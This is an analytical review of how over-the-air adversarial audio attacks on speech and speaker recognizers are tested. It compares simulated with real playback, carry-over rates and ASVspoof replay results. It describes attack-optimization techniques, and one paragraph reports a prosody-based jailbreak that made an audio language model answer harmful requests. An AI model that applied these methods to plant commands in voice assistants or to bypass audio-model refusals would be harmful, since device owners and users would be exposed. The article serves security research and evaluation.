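# Simulated and real playback results in research on over-the-air audio attacks

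## How adversarial audio is delivered to a recognizer in tests

Adversarial audio is sound altered so that a speech-processing system gives a wrong output, often one the attacker chose in advance. In much of the research, a researcher makes a clip on a computer, gives it to the system as a file and reads the result. An attack on a smart speaker in somebody's kitchen would need a loudspeaker to play the clip and a microphone to pick it up. Many papers report "over-the-air" attacks that survive this process, but their test methods vary widely. Some researchers played clips to a working voice assistant, some recorded the playback and uploaded the recording, and some ran the clip through a room simulator without using a loudspeaker.

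### Recognizers and attacks on them

A recognizer can be a speech recognizer, which turns speech into text, or a speaker recognizer, which works out who is talking, either by picking one person from a known group (identification) or by checking a claimed identity (verification). *The Faults in our ASRs* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), a survey of attacks on both, describes a pipeline that the two largely share. Software filters the recording, finds the stretches that contain speech, cuts them into overlapping frames of about 20 milliseconds and reduces each frame to a short list of numbers describing its spectrum. A model, now usually a neural network, turns those numbers into probabilities. In a speaker recognizer, these are probabilities over people, and this is the last step. A speech recognizer has one more step, decoding, which assembles the most likely text from the probabilities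 for each frame.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the recognizer produces any wrong output, while a targeted attack needs a particular one. If the speaker says "lock", for example, an untargeted attack can make the recognizer write any other word, but a targeted attack might need it to write "open". Abdullah and colleagues suggest that "clock" would be an easier target than "open", so targeted attacks vary in difficulty.

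The difference matters for reading the numbers. Researchers often report a word error rate, which is

(substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words in the reference text.

In a targeted attack, word error rate is usually measured against the attacker's phrase, so 0% means complete success. In an untargeted attack, it is measured against what the speaker said, so a higher rate means a more successful attack. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026), for instance, reports a word error rate of 78.23% for its adversarial clips after real playback, which is a strong result for an untargeted attack but would be a poor one for a targeted attack.

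Another common measure of the alteration's size is the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the power of the original sound with the power of what the attacker added, in decibels. At 0 dB the two are equal, and at 10 dB the original has ten times the power. In *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) warn that the ratio measures the change to the signal and not what a listener notices. Their survey shows that playback tends to require a stronger alteration. For CommanderSong, an attack that hides commands in music, they list 14 to 18.6 dB for the digital version and 1.3 to 1.5 dB for the physical one, so the alteration in the playback clips was nearly as strong as the song. The gap is much smaller for a later attack, Devil's Whisper, at 9.39 to 13.36 dB for the digital version and 7.86 to 12.10 dB for the physical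 one. The same column lists −15 to −45 for a 2018 attack by Carlini and Wagner, but they measured the alteration relative to the original, so a more negative number means a quieter change.

### Why playback can undo an alteration

Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, wrote that earlier work had assumed direct input to the recognizer, and that its clips failed in the physical world because of reverberation and noise. In *AS2T* (2022), a paper on attacking speaker recognizers, Chen and colleagues note that loudspeakers and microphones also distort clips by boosting some frequencies and weakening others. They add that the usual optimization methods can create sharp spikes that a loudspeaker cannot reproduce accurately. They knew of no systematic research on how much this matters.

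Reverberation mixes earlier sound into each frame the recognizer analyses, because a room's many reflections can last several tenths of a second, far longer than a 20-millisecond frame. Recognizers can usually still transcribe ordinary speech, because its cues are strong and spread over many frames, and because developers train them on recordings from many places. A small adversarial alteration is more fragile. It is a precise pattern of quiet changes that pushes one model's output over a decision boundary, and a modest change in level or timing can push the output back.

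Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, put numbers on the contrast, using simulated rooms. Adversarial clips that the team had made without regard to playback produced the target sentence 100% of the time as files and 0% of the time in the rooms. For clean speech the word error rate went from 4.47% to 15.42%. In their survey, Abdullah and colleagues call the effect of playback on ordinary speech negligible, which seems too strong in light of these figures: the share of clean sentences that the recognizer got entirely right fell from 58.6% to 31.4%. (The file figures come from 1,000 clips and the room figures from 100, so the comparison is a little rough.)

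### Five delivery paths

A tester can get a clip to a recognizer in five ways, and each adds or removes links in the chain.

| Path | What the signal passes through | What a success shows | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| File | Any file compression; the recognizer's own processing | The recognizer gives the wrong output for this exact file | Loudspeaker, air, microphone, device software |
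| Cable | Conversion to a voltage and back; often the device's sound processing | The alteration survives the converters and that processing | Loudspeaker, room, microphone |
| Simulated playback | A computed model of a room, sometimes of equipment and noise; then as for a file | The alteration survives the effects in the model | Every real effect outside the model |
| Record-and-upload | Loudspeaker, air, microphone, recording software; then as for a file | The alteration survives one real playback chain | Wake word, live processing and response of a product |
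| Live device | Loudspeaker, air, the device's microphones, echo cancellation, noise suppression, wake-word detection, often compression; then recognizer and command software | The product responds as the attacker wants, under the test conditions | Other products, rooms, positions and software versions |

File tests have the shortest chain. *AS2T* calls this an "API attack", after the online interfaces through which programs submit audio, and describes it as introducing no disruption to the clip. However, the recognizer's own pre-processing still acts on the file. When Chen and colleagues ran file tests on DeepSpeech, an open-source speech recognizer, it had trouble with the first word of the target phrase. They suspected that the software that detects speech or removes noise was the cause, so they added an extra "hey" before the phrase and left that word out of the scoring. A file test can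 also simulate an attack that would be impossible in practice. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) notes that some speaker verification systems give an attacker no way to submit a file, so the attacker has to play the sound aloud.

For a cable test, the tester plugs the audio output of the playback machine into the microphone input of the phone or computer under test. The signal then follows the same path as sound from the microphone, but the room does not affect it, so if a clip works as a file and fails by cable, reverberation cannot be the reason. The method needs a device with an input socket, which rules out most smart speakers.

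Simulated playback is a file test in which software first processes the clip, usually by combining it with a room impulse response, which is what a microphone would record if a very short click came from the loudspeaker's position. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* instead describes a neural network that takes an original recording and generates the version expected after replay. Researchers use such simulators both to make the audio more robust as they create it and to test finished clips. Szurley and Kolter (2019), in *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks*, used simulation only for the first purpose, then played the clips from a loudspeaker to a microphone in an anechoic chamber, a room whose walls absorb nearly all reflections. The test used real air and hardware but involved little of the reverberation the clips had been prepared to withstand. In a variant with two loudspeakers,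 one for the original sound and one for the alteration, the recognizer returned the target phrase without error in three trials out of four.

In record-and-upload tests, the audio is played through a loudspeaker and recorded, and the recording is submitted to the recognizer as a file. For *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (2019), Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues put a loudspeaker on a conference table with a microphone one foot away, and submitted the recordings as .wav files to seven speech recognizers. They counted a success only if the recognizer transcribed the whole phrase correctly. The results ranged from 2 out of 4 clips for Wit.ai to 4 out of 4 for the Bing and Google services, with 15 out of 15 for DeepSpeech. The table also lists 4 out of 4 for Kaldi-DNN, but according to the text, none of the initial clips worked on it after playback,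 and the team switched to less distorted ones. Unusually, the attack distorts a spoken command until people hear noise, while keeping the features that recognizers extract. Its high scores are therefore little evidence of how well playback would work for attacks that depend on a faint added sound.

A record-and-upload test needs a control with unaltered speech, at least when the attack is untargeted, because playback alone causes some errors. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* includes this control in a test that played clips indoors, recorded them on smartphones and gave the recordings to the recognizer. The word error rate was 7.45% for clean speech and 78.23% for adversarial audio, so the recording chain explains only a small part of the adversarial error rate. The volume was fixed and the phone faced the loudspeaker. The paper leaves other rooms, devices, distances and noise levels to future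 work. The phones were used only to record, so no assistant on them had to respond.

In a test on a live device, the audio has to pass through every stage of the product. A smart speaker typically waits for a wake word such as "Ok Google" before it passes anything on. Echo cancellation subtracts the device's own output from what its microphones pick up, noise suppression tries to remove whatever is not speech, and many products then compress the sound and send it to a server. After transcription, further software interprets the text as a command. Abdullah and colleagues left wake words out of their 2019 phrases, reasoning that makers tune each system to detect its own wake word, which would have let them distort that part more and biased the results. This was sensible for comparing recognizers, but the test skipped a step that an attack on a real speaker must pass. A failure on a live device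 is harder to interpret than a failure elsewhere because the tester usually cannot see which stage stopped the clip.

*ALIF* (2024), an attack on commercial speech platforms, divides over-the-air targets along this same boundary, into online recognition services and voice assistants such as smart speakers. It includes the online services because small companies may buy speech recognition instead of building it. That is a fair reason to test them, since those companies' products record sound and send it to such a service. However, success with an uploaded recording does not show that the attack works on a smart speaker.

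### What "over the line" and "over the air" mean

The most explicit naming scheme comes from the 2020 survey by Abdullah and colleagues, who sort attacks by the medium that carries the sound:

- Over-Line: the attacker passes a .wav file directly to the recognizer, with no loss.
- Over-Air: a loudspeaker plays the clip and a microphone records it.
- Over-Telephony-Network: the clip travels through a phone call to a system that transcribes the call, and suffers compression, lost packets and uneven timing on the way.
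- Over-Others: everything else, for example mp3 compression.

They rank these media by difficulty. An attack that survives only mp3 compression counts as stronger than one that works only as a file, and weaker than one that survives a phone network or the air. Of the 18 attacks in their overview, nine have "line" as their only medium. Only one, an untargeted attack, has the telephone network as a medium.

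In this scheme, "line" means an upload, not a wire. Abdullah and colleagues had already used "over-the-line" in that sense in 2019, and *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* still used it for direct digital input in 2025. The scheme has no separate category for tests that use a physical cable. Neither does the one from Chen and colleagues, who call an attack digital if it starts at the recognizer's pre-processing and physical if it starts as sound reaching a sensor. The two surveys therefore can't be used to determine how common cable tests are, and a paper's use of "over the line" is not evidence that its tests used a cable.

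The four media categories also obscure differences that matter for judging a playback claim. Over-Air covers both record-and-upload and live-device tests, and simulated playback has no category of its own. Perhaps for this reason, the two surveys disagree about individual papers. Chen and colleagues classify Cocaine Noodles, an early attack with distorted commands, as digital, while Abdullah and colleagues list it as working over the air at 30 centimetres. Chen and colleagues classify the Kenansville attack as physical, but Abdullah and colleagues, whose lead author also led that work, list only files and phone calls for it.

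### An over-the-air result without a loudspeaker

The paper by Qin and colleagues is the hardest to classify. Chen and colleagues class its attack as physical. Abdullah and colleagues list it as Over-Line only in their overview, but in their text they name it among the few attacks on clean-sounding audio that "can work Over-Air". In a companion table, which draws on replies from the papers' authors, they mark the attack as untested, and not expected to work, at a distance or on other equipment.

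The team attacked Lingvo, a Google speech recognizer, with full knowledge of how it works. They used 1,000 random room configurations to make the clips robust, then tested 100 clips in 100 other simulated rooms drawn from the same distribution. The robust clips produced the exact target sentence 63% to 65% of the time, depending on how loud an alteration the team allowed. The team then tried to make the alterations harder to hear. This worked for 81% of the robust clips, which had a success rate of about 50%, although 83% of listeners still reported noise in them, compared with 6% for clean audio.

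These are good results for simulated playback. More than half of the louder robust clips succeeded in rooms that the team had not used to make them, where the earlier clips had all failed. But the test rooms came from the same simulator and the same range of settings as the training rooms, so the tests also left out any real effect that was missing from training. The paper defines robustness as surviving a loudspeaker and a microphone, but it reports achieving this only in simulated environments and concludes that the clips "do not play fully over-the-air".

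The same conclusion describes examples that remain effective after being "played over-the-air (processed by random room environment simulators)". A reader who overlooks the parenthetical will think the attack was physical. The overview by Abdullah and colleagues accurately labels it a file attack, since the recognizer received only files. However, that label doesn't show that a clip that still works after processing through a hundred simulated rooms has passed a harder test than one that works only when unaltered.

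A paper's threat model, which sets out what the attacker can do, may also cover more than the experiments measure. In *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs*, Qian and Li (2026) try to get language models that take sound as input to answer harmful requests they should refuse. They keep the words of the requests fixed and change how they are spoken. When the model Qwen2-Audio received the requests as files, a panicked voice succeeded for 38 of 95 prompts, against 4 of 95 for a neutral voice. The threat model also allows the attacker to play the audio over the air, which Qian and Li tested with a smartphone at one metre in a quiet room. Harmful answers still occurred, though less often than with direct digital input. Full audited trial counts were not available, so Qian and Li give no rate and call the test a descriptive pilot.

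## What a simulated room models and what it leaves out

The value of a simulated-playback test depends on what its model contains, and most models start from one equation:

recorded signal = played signal ∗ room impulse response + noise

The star stands for convolution. Digital audio is a list of numbers called samples, commonly 16,000 per second for speech. Convolution treats every sample of the played signal as a separate small click. Each click sets off its own copy of the room impulse response, scaled to the size of that sample, and the recording is the sum of all these overlapping copies. If x is the played signal, h the impulse response and y the recording, then

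y[n] = h[0]·x[n] + h[1]·x[n−1] + h[2]·x[n−2] + … + noise[n]

where n numbers the samples. With a response that lasts 0.4 seconds, every recorded sample is a mixture of 6,400 played ones.

The equation holds if playback is linear and time-invariant. Linear means that doubling the volume of a sound doubles the recording, and that two sounds played together produce the sum of their separate recordings. Time-invariant means that playing the same sound later would produce the same recording. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Real-Time, Universal, and Robust Adversarial Attacks Against Speaker Recognition Systems*, note that researchers commonly treat sound in a room this way. This is a very good approximation for the air in the room as long as nothing moves, but a worse one for the playback and recording equipment.

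### Simulated and measured responses

The standard way to compute the impulse response of an empty, box-shaped room is the image-source method, which treats each wall as a mirror. Sound that bounces once off a wall reaches the microphone as if it had travelled in a straight line from a mirror image of the loudspeaker behind that wall. For each further bounce, the simulator mirrors the image again. Each image adds one spike to the impulse response, delayed by the distance from the image to the microphone divided by the speed of sound, about 343 metres per second. The spike's height halves when that distance doubles, and it shrinks further with every bounce because walls absorb some of the sound.

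If a loudspeaker and a microphone stand two metres apart, each one metre from the same wall, the loudspeaker's mirror image is one metre behind the wall and 2.83 metres from the microphone. The reflection arrives 2.4 milliseconds after the direct sound, with 71% of its amplitude before any loss in the wall. A full response requires this calculation for every reflection. In a room of 5 × 5 × 3 metres, about 2,250 reflections arrive within the first tenth of a second, so simulators usually limit the number of bounces.

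A tester can also measure a room's response by playing a tone that sweeps through the frequencies of interest, recording it, and calculating the response from the recording. The result includes the effects of the sofa, the half-open door and the curtains, which absorb high frequencies more than low ones. It also includes the linear effects of the loudspeaker and microphone used for the measurement, which may differ from those used in the attack. Each measurement covers only one pair of loudspeaker and microphone positions, whereas a simulator can produce thousands of responses in different rooms with little effort. However, simple simulations assume smooth walls, an empty room and a loudspeaker that radiates equally in all directions.

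### What one reflection does

Even a single reflection shows why position matters so much. Let it arrive one millisecond after the direct sound, at half the amplitude. At 500 Hz, one millisecond is half a cycle, so the reflection works against the direct sound and the gain is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. At 1000 Hz it is a full cycle, the two add up, and the gain is 1.5. For a delay of τ seconds, the gain at frequency f is

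|1 + 0.5·e^(−2πifτ)|

and the lowest frequency at which the reflection cancels most is 1/(2τ).

If the microphone moves so that the reflected path becomes about 17 centimetres longer relative to the direct one, the delay grows to 1.5 milliseconds and the first dip moves from 500 Hz to about 333 Hz. If the reflection keeps its strength, the gain at 500 Hz rises from 0.5 to about 1.1, while the gain at 1000 Hz falls from 1.5 to 0.5. An alteration an attacker tuned to the old position would then arrive at a third of its intended strength at 1000 Hz. A real room has thousands of reflections, and moving the microphone changes all their delays at once.

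To make a clip that still works when played over the air, researchers optimize its average performance across many simulated rooms or positions, so that it does not rely on the peaks and dips of any one of them. Xie and colleagues drew one simulated response at random for each optimization step.

Their attack adds a short noise pattern, repeated as needed, to an enrolled person's speech so that a recognizer with 109 enrolled speakers identifies the speaker as the person the attacker chose. The team simulated a 5 × 5 × 3 metre room with 120 random placements of the loudspeaker and microphone, using the room responses from 100 placements to make the patterns and those from the other 20 to test them. In these tests, patterns made with the room responses succeeded in 90.19% of attempts on average. Patterns of the same strength made without them succeeded in 1.33%, slightly more than the 0.9%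 expected from a random choice among 109 people, although such patterns had succeeded in 99.95% of attempts when the audio files were given directly to the recognizer.

Averaging over positions clearly works within the simulation. However, all 20 test placements were in the same simulated empty, box-shaped room as the other 100, and Xie and colleagues played none of the patterns aloud. Their equation also applies the same room response to the speech and the noise pattern, as if both came from one loudspeaker. The simulation therefore does not cover one of the paper's scenarios, in which a hidden loudspeaker plays the noise while the victim is talking. There, the two sounds start from different places and reach the microphone through different room responses.

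### What the model omits

A tester can include a linear, time-invariant effect in the impulse response without changing the rest of the simulation. Non-linear effects need an extra stage, because no impulse response can represent them.

| Effect | What it does | Linear? | Could a simulation add it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loudspeaker frequency response | Boosts some frequencies and weakens others | Yes | Yes, with one more convolution, using a measured response of the device |
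| Loudspeaker distortion | Creates frequencies that were not in the clip, especially at high volume | No | Approximately, from measurements of each device at each volume |
| Loudspeaker directivity | Sends more sound forwards than sideways, especially at high frequencies | Yes | Yes, with a different filter for each direction in which sound leaves the loudspeaker |
| Microphone clipping | Cuts off peaks above the highest level the microphone can record | No | Yes, and easily, if the tester knows the level |
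| Automatic gain | Turns quiet passages up and loud ones down | No, since the gain depends on the sound | Only if the tester knows or can guess the rule |
| Furniture | Blocks, absorbs and scatters sound | Yes, while nothing moves | Yes, with a measured response or a detailed model of the room, though not with an empty box |
| Time offset | Shifts the clip relative to the recognizer's frames | Yes | Yes, with a random delay |
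| Processing in the device | Suppresses noise, cancels echo, compresses the sound | Mostly not | Only by running the same software or imitating it |

The time offset is the easiest of these to overlook. A file always starts at the same point in the recognizer's first frame, but a recording of playback can start at any moment. If a recognizer begins a new frame every 10 milliseconds and the audio has 16,000 samples per second, there are 160 possible alignments, and an ordinary file test covers only one of them.

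Device processing is the hardest part to add to a simulation. Manufacturers rarely publish the details, the software may change with an update, and much of it adapts to the sound the microphones have just picked up. The same clip may therefore be processed differently after silence than after music. A simulation that omits device processing can still predict the result of a record-and-upload test fairly well if the recording app does little processing, but it is much less informative about a smart speaker.

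Loudspeaker distortion is also difficult to simulate, but researchers have modelled it. *ASVspoof 2019* (Wang, Yamagishi and colleagues, 2019) describes a database of simulated recordings for developing systems that detect played-back speech. The team measured loudspeakers in phones, laptops, tablets, headphones and stand-alone units, one metre from a microphone in a nearly echo-free room. This gave 40 sets of measurements, with many devices measured at two volumes. The distortion model raises the played signal to each power from one to five, filters each result with its own impulse response, and adds the filtered signals together. This allows the simulation to produce non-linear distortion using ordinary convolutions.

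A simulation with an ideal loudspeaker leaves out the limits measured in these devices. The lowest frequency they reproduced adequately ranged from about 200 Hz to 1,500 Hz, so some would lose most of an alteration placed in the lower part of the speech range. Wang and colleagues put the iPhone SE in their high-quality group at low volume but in their low-quality group at high volume, so an attacker who turns up the sound to overcome noise may add distortion. The simulation also left out microphone effects, because the team assumed that loudspeaker effects would dominate. That assumption is reasonable for a microphone within its normal range, but it means the simulation doesn't cover clipping.

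### Learning the playback chain from recordings

In *An Initial Investigation of Neural Replay Simulator for Over-the-Air Adversarial Perturbations*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to imitate playback as a whole instead of modelling each effect separately. They objected that the room-response method concentrates on reverberation and neglects the devices, and that measured responses have to be taken again for each room.

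To train the network, the team used 40,000 adversarial clips derived from 2,500 utterances, with each clip paired with a recording of its real playback. They set aside 1,000 pairs for validation. After training, they kept the network fixed and used it in place of the usual room response when making new clips.

The team made attack clips from 2,500 other utterances, played them on a mid-range Android phone and recorded them on an iPhone half a metre away in a soundproof studio. They then gave the recordings to the speaker verifiers, so this was a record-and-upload test. Every clip had already succeeded as a file, so the success rates after playback are also carry-over rates. The table gives these rates in percent for clips made with full knowledge of the verifier under attack.

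| Verifier | No simulator | Simulator only | Simulator and file jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-vector | 90.8 | 93.6 | 99.8 |
| RawNet3 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 4.9 |
| ECAPA-TDNN | 67.4 | 71.5 | 98.0 |
| ResNet | 53.1 | 58.1 | 91.5 |
| Average | 53.3 | 56.4 | 73.6 |

The simulator alone added only about three percentage points on average. The large improvement came from the joint method, which alternates between making the clip work through the simulator and making it work as a file, and stops when the clip works both ways. It is unclear how much of that improvement comes from better simulation. A clip that has to meet two conditions may need a stronger alteration, which would tend to survive playback better regardless of the simulation. Li and colleagues used the same step size throughout and stopped each method at its first success, but they did not report how strong the finished alterations were.

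The experiment also does not measure what a learned model adds to room responses, because the baseline used no simulation. That comparison would have been especially useful in an ordinary living room. At half a metre from the phone in a soundproof studio, there was probably little reverberation for a room model to capture, and the network must have learned mostly the effects of the two phones. The paper considers only one loudspeaker and one microphone, so it is unclear whether the network would help with a different pair.

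The same paper suggests that optimizing an attack with a poor model of playback can work less well than optimizing it without one. It compares six versions of the network, each trained with a different measure of the gap between predicted and real recordings. Average success after playback ranged from 42.5% to 57.7%, and three versions did worse than the 53.3% achieved without a simulator. Those three all included a comparison of raw waveforms, while the better versions relied at least partly on spectra.

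### Simulated and real replay in ASVspoof

Much larger comparisons of simulated and real playback come from research on detecting replay attacks. In a replay attack, someone records an authorized person's voice and plays the recording, without adversarial changes, to a speaker verifier. The defender has to detect that the sound came from a loudspeaker. ASVspoof, a series of public challenges for such detectors, used simulated replay in 2019 and real replay in 2021.

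The 2019 simulation passed genuine speech through a virtual room once. For replayed speech, it simulated the attacker's recording, then a loudspeaker, then the room again. Wang and colleagues defined 27 acoustic configurations from three ranges each of room size, reverberation time and distance between talker and microphone. They combined these with nine replay configurations, from three ranges of distance between the attacker and the talker and three grades of loudspeaker, including a hypothetical perfect one. The team used simulation so that they could change one factor at a time and hold the rest constant, which is very hard to do with real rooms. The largest simulated room had a floor area of only 20 square metres.

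The organizers scored detectors by their equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the percentage of replayed clips a detector misses equals the percentage of genuine clips it wrongly flags. Guessing gives 50%. *ASVspoof 2019* (Nautsch, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports that on simulated replay, the five best entries had rates between 0.39% and 0.77%. The same five detectors had rates between 20.02% and 33.66% on a hidden set of real replay recordings that the organizers had also prepared.

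One of the organizers' baselines, a simple statistical model, did much worse than these five in simulation, with 11.04%, but beat all of them on the real recordings, with 12.73%. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *ASVspoof 2021*, see evidence in the 2019 results that detectors had over-fitted to simulated attacks by learning features of the simulation that real playback does not share.

The 2021 challenge focused on this gap. Participants again trained their detectors on the simulated data from 2019, but the organizers tested them on real playback recorded in nine rooms, with three types of microphone at six positions in each room. A high-quality loudspeaker replaced the live talker, so even the "genuine" speech was played through a loudspeaker. Yamagishi, Wang and colleagues (2021) report in *ASVspoof 2021* that the best entry had an equal error rate of 24.25%. The baseline that had done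 so well on the hidden real recordings from 2019 scored 38.07%, so its earlier success did not carry over to the new recordings.

The organizers also hid a simulated subset among the 2021 test data. They measured impulse responses and background noise in the same rooms, with the same microphones, and used the 2019 tool to generate both genuine and replayed speech from these measurements. The ten best detectors typically did worse on this subset than on the real recordings, although one might expect scores between those for the old simulation and those for real recordings. For four of them, the challenge's main cost measure was above 0.99, on a scale where 1 means the detector contributes nothing.

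Liu and colleagues suggest that the simulation lost traces of real recording and playback that help detectors. It also lost differences between conditions. On real recordings, replay was harder to detect when the attacker had used a better microphone or loudspeaker, but in the simulated subset it was about equally hard for most detectors across rooms and devices. The subset covered only one distance and angle, but the results show that measured room responses alone do not make a simulation realistic, and that simulated results can be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic.

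This evidence applies to adversarial audio only by analogy. Replay detectors rely on the traces that playback leaves in a recording, and those same traces can make an adversarial clip fail. If a simulator omits traces and so makes detection harder, it could also make an attack look easier. But optimizing a clip against a simulator carries the same risk as training a detector on its output, because both processes can exploit details that exist only in the simulator.

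More recent simulations include more detail. In *Acoustic Simulation Framework for Multi-Channel Replay Speech Detection*, Neri and Virtanen (2025) used measured directivity patterns for human talkers and four loudspeakers, so that sound leaves the source differently in each direction. They also added recorded background noise and a choice of wall, floor and ceiling materials, and simulated devices with two to seven microphones. But their microphones are ideal, responding equally to all directions and frequencies, and their equations are all linear and include nothing like the 2019 distortion model.

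Neri and Virtanen trained detectors on this synthetic data alone. On synthetic test recordings, equal error rates ranged from 8.3% to 14.4%, depending on the detector and the number of microphones. On real recordings made outdoors, in a quiet study room and in a moving vehicle, most rates were near 50%. Results were better in an indoor lounge, where the best rate was 19.2%, give or take 8.9 points. Source positions were fixed in the lounge but varied widely in the study room. The simulation always placed the talker within ten degrees of straight ahead. Neri and Virtanen consider this mismatch the most likely cause of the failure in the study room, though they could not separate its effect from that of a difference in background noise.

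The study also tested which features carried over from simulated to real sound. Outdoors, giving the detector the phase differences between neighbouring microphones reduced the average error from 53.6% to 46.1%, while giving it the spectrum at each microphone raised the error to 55.2%. The margins of error are wide and all three figures are close to guessing. A plausible explanation is that phase differences depend mainly on where the sound comes from, which a simulator can compute accurately, while spectra depend on materials and noise, which it can only approximate. If that is right, simulation is least dependable for fine spectral detail, on which many adversarial alterations rely.

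## The same attack measured in simulation and in a real room

Replay detection results give only indirect evidence of how far a simulator misleads an attacker. Testing the same adversarial clips both as files or in simulated playback and through a real loudspeaker measures this more directly, but few researchers have published both results. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) reports that most earlier work on such attacks was entirely digital and did not fully model the distortion that microphones, rooms and air introduce.

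### The carry-over rate

The carry-over rate is the share of previously successful examples that also succeed when really played:

carry-over rate = examples that succeed in both tests ÷ examples that succeed in the file test or simulated playback

If the earlier test used plain files, the rate measures how much playback damages the clips. It measures how well the simulation predicts results in the room if the earlier test used simulated playback, because a clip that works in a perfect simulation should also work in the room.

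Calculating the carry-over rate requires a paired design, in which the tester runs both tests on the same clips and records both results for each one. Suppose 60 of 100 clips work as files and 30 work when played in a room. If those 30 all worked as files, the carry-over rate is 30 ÷ 60, or 50%. However, a clip optimized for reverberant rooms can fail as a file and still work in a room. If that happened with 10 of the 30, the rate is 20 ÷ 60, or 33%.

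When a paper gives only two overall success rates for one set of clips, a reader can still work out limits on the carry-over rate, which is the share of clips successful in the earlier test that also succeed after playback. If a is the success rate in the earlier test and b is the rate after playback, the carry-over rate lies between (a + b − 1)/a and b/a, and always between 0 and 1. These limits do not apply if the two rates come from different clips.

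Li, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks Against Speaker Recognition Systems*, reported success rates of 98% for digital attacks and 50% over the air. If both rates came from the same clips, the carry-over rate would be between 49% and 51%. But the headline figures do not establish that the clips were the same, and the digital clips may have been a separate set, because the team added an estimated room response to the optimization to prepare clips for playback. Dividing 50 by 98 is therefore not a safe way to calculate a carry-over rate. CommanderSong, for instance, used separate sets, and its playback clips were altered far more strongly than its digital ones.

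Some researchers play only clips that have already worked as files, as Li, Wang and colleagues did in their 2023 phone-to-phone test. A later dataset paper, *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection*, covers eight speaker verifiers, three playback devices and three recording devices. It reports a success rate of at least 33.5% after playback, and an average gain of 17.8 percentage points from a learned playback simulator. These figures alone do not show what share of the clips that worked as files also worked after playback, because the basic attack algorithm returns its last version of a clip even if that version never fooled the verifier.

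### From 86% to zero in a small office

The most detailed comparison for speech recognition is in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* by Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023). They attacked an openly available recognizer from the SpeechBrain toolkit, with full access to the model. They tried to make it transcribe each of 50 clips of people reading aloud as each of four phrases. The shortest phrase was "Please open the door" and the longest had eight words.

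The team compared four versions of the attack. The baseline version limited the overall size of the alteration, while the psychoacoustic version tried to hide it under louder sounds in the original. Neither accounted for the room. The robust and combined versions both prepared the clips for playback, with the robust version keeping the baseline's size limit and the combined version hiding the alteration.

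In this preparation, each optimization step added a little noise, applied eight newly generated room impulse responses and shifted the clip's start by a random amount. The impulse responses came from FAST-RIR, a neural network that predicts them from the room's dimensions, its sound absorption and the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone.

With the robust version, the optimizer found a working clip in 143 of 200 attempts, including 49 of 50 for "Please open the door" but only 24 of 50 for the longest phrase. The team tested each clip in simulation with ten random transformations, again using generated room responses.

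The team then played the clips in a small, fairly quiet office. A Dockin D Fine loudspeaker and a Blue Yeti microphone stood 50 centimetres apart on a desk. They played and recorded each clip ten times and gave the recordings to the recognizer as files.

For "Please open the door", the robust clips produced the exact phrase in 86.16% of simulated tests and in none of the office plays. The word error rate for this phrase, measured against the attacker's words, was 10.67% in simulation and 95.03% in the office. None of the four versions produced any of the four target phrases in full in the office, so the carry-over rate was zero, whether counted by clip or by play.

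Ettenhofer and colleagues inspected the results for the clips made without room responses and found that the recognizer still transcribed the original sentences. The loudspeaker, office and microphone had removed the attack but left the speech clear enough for the recognizer to understand.

One table in the paper probably has the labels of its two middle columns swapped. It lists word error rates at 50 centimetres of 98.96% for the baseline version, 99.95% for the robust one, 94.80% for the psychoacoustic one and 97.40% for the combined one, and according to its caption the robust version is the worst. In the text, however, 94.80% and 97.40% are the rates for the two versions that used room responses, and in two later tables the rate for the robust version is 94.80%.

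The reported averages imply that the team played all 143 clips, or 1,430 plays at each distance. The plain average of the robust version's results for the four phrases is 95.29%, not the reported 94.80%. Weighting each phrase by the number of clips the robust version produced for it gives 94.81%, and the same weighting reproduces the averages at the other two distances almost exactly.

With the corrected labels, the simulation also ranked the two room-aware versions in the wrong order. Averaged over the four phrases, the combined version had a lower word error rate than the robust version in simulation (26.44% against 36.54%) but a higher one in the office (97.40% against 94.80%). The office difference is small, and both attacks failed there. But the combined clips did worse even though they were altered much more heavily, with an average signal-to-noise ratio of 3.60 dB against 15.64 dB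 for the robust clips.

Ettenhofer and colleagues also tested whether it helps to generate new room responses at every step instead of drawing them from a fixed pool. They used "Please open the door" for this test and varied the pool's size and whether its responses came from one room or many.

| Room responses used to make the clips | Exact phrase in simulation | Exact phrase in the office | Word error rate in the office |
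|---|---|---|---|
| 32, all from one room | 14.00% | 0.00% | 100.00% |
| 32, from various rooms | 18.36% | 0.00% | 100.00% |
| 128, all from one room | 47.84% | 0.00% | 99.85% |
| 128, from various rooms | 45.71% | 0.00% | 99.55% |
| New ones at every step | 86.16% | 0.00% | 95.03% |

(For the last row, the paper's own table prints 94.80%, the average over all four phrases. The 95.03% here is the result for this phrase alone.)

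The simulated success rates differ by a factor of six, but the exact success rates in the office are identical. Ettenhofer and colleagues conclude that the advantage of new room responses also appears in physical conditions. This is true of the word error rate, since some recordings produced individual words from the target phrase, but an attacker who needs the whole command would have gained nothing.

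### Fitting the simulation to the office

The original simulation covered reverberation times (roughly how long a sound takes to die away) from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. The team did not know the office's reverberation time, so they made clips for narrower ranges and played them to find which range worked best. They again used only the phrase "Please open the door".

Clips made for 0.2 to 0.5 seconds had a word error rate of 81.39%, compared with 95.03% for clips made for 0.4 to 0.8 seconds. The second figure is identical to the result for the original range, so it could be a copying error. The team then split the better range into three, and the word error rates were 86.65% for 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, 77.97% for 0.3 to 0.4 and 74.82% for 0.4 to 0.5. Clips made for 0.4 to 0.5 seconds produced the exact phrase in 8.40% of plays, and much of this came from two clips that worked every time.

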